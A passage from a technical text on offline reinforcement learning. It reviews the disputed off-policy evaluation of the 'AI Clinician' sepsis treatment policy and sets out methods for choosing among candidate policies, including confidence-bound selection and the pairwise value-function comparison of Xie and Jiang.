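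Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had examined this kind of evaluation a few months earlier. They tested their own policy, also with 750 states, so their figures don't measure the AI Clinician's effective sample size. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had non-zero weights. These patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. With 25 patients and a mortality rate of 21%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, even if those patients are representative.

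The estimators also disagreed. The unweighted ones gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. An estimate from the fitted model was about 70, although saving every patient after 13 steps would score only 51. Weighted doubly robust estimates were higher for the learned policy than for the doctors, but weighted importance sampling showed no such advantage and gave its highest value to never treating anyone.

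As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found that this pattern can be an artefact. When they plotted mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses, a random policy and one that never treats produced U-shaped curves similar to the learned policy's. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the dose categories are so low that recommending them looks much like recommending no treatment.

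Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of giving neither drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the weighting largely discounted patients who received intensive treatment and died anyway. In their own replication, the learned policy recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. But they used 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and hourly instead of four-hour steps, so this wasn't a direct test of the AI Clinician.

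Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the zero-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same bias does not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This is a good answer to the charge that the policy withholds treatment. However, it doesn't show that the patients with high weights were representative, and the same method had ranked a bad policy above the doctors.

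The reply also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, almost a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Simulated patients under the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The simulation fits well for the decisions doctors usually made, but this match is little evidence of its accuracy after rare treatments, which hardly affect the average. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and said that their system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients.

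Later medical studies describe the same danger. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, a study of sepsis treatment, warns that a policy of never treating critical patients could score very well, because its evaluation would give almost no weight to patients who died under treatment. For low blood pressure, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* reports effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with about 1,000 for current practice. Its method reached these sizes by giving advice only where similar patients had received several reasonable treatments. This makes the evaluation more credible but leaves the remaining decisions to the doctors.

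### Choosing among candidate policies

Researchers usually train many policies with different thresholds, networks and stopping times, and then have to pick one. Picking the policy with the highest value, as estimated by the learner that produced it, would favour the learner that overestimates most. In the checkers study, Chu and colleagues judged each run by how close its estimated value came to the average return in the data. Conservative Q-learning did best by this measure, with an error of 0.23 in its best setting. The measure penalises wild estimates, but it would also penalise a correct prediction that a policy will do much better than the data's average.

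Importance sampling on held-back data compares policies more directly when episodes are short. Jiang and Xie note that companies already do this for single decisions, often adding a little random exploration to make later evaluation possible. For longer episodes, the estimates can vary so much that which policy scores highest is a matter of luck. It is safer to rank the policies by a lower confidence bound, here the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error, and to keep the current policy if none beats it.

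Jiang and Li tested this rule on Mountain Car. The doubly robust estimator allowed larger improvements than importance sampling because its standard errors were smaller. They also produced deliberately bad candidates by minimising the return. Both methods accepted more of these bad candidates when the safety margin was smaller, but at 5,000 episodes the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling. These results come from data with random actions, where every action had support.

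A different approach is to compare value functions instead of policies. As with minimising the Bellman error directly, the average squared difference between a function and its targets can favour the wrong function when transitions are random. Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to state A, which pays 1, or state B, which pays 0, and the episode then ends. With no discounting, and half of the records from the starting state, two candidates compare as follows:

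| Candidate | Start | A | B | Average squared difference from targets | Score by group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.18 |

The last column uses the method of Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, which compares candidates in pairs:

1. Round the values of two candidates, $f$ and $f'$, to a grid.
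2. Group the state-action pairs that have the same rounded values under both functions.
3. Compute the targets $r + \gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')$ from the data and average them within each group.
4. Score $f$ by the root mean square difference between its values and these group averages.
5. Repeat for every $f'$, keep the worst score for each $f$, and choose the function with the lowest worst score.

Averaging within groups removes the random variation in the targets. If $f$ is the optimal value function $Q^*$, its values agree with the group averages in every comparison, apart from sampling and rounding errors. If $f$ is a poor candidate, comparing it with $Q^*$ reveals the error, because the groups used in that comparison are fine enough to represent $Q^*$. It doesn't matter which of two poor candidates wins against the other.

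The guarantee requires $Q^*$ to be among the candidates, but not Bellman completeness. Ten candidates require only 100 comparisons, so the method is practical for choosing among trained networks, but it would be far too slow for searching a large function class. If no candidate equals $Q^*$, the possible loss grows in proportion to the error of the closest one, with a multiplier of at least $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

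The required number of transitions is of the order of

$$\frac{C^2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For ten candidates, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is more than $10^{15}$ times $C^2$. The coverage condition is also stricter than the classical one. In every state, the data must include every action with a probability of at least $1/C_A$, and no transition may lead to a state more than $C_S$ times as often as that state occurs in the data. The coefficient $C$ is the product of $C_A$ and $C_S$. This stricter condition is why the result doesn't contradict the lower bound proved by Foster and colleagues. With 25 treatments, $C_A$ is at least 25, and it is infinite if doctors never use one of those treatments for some group of patients.
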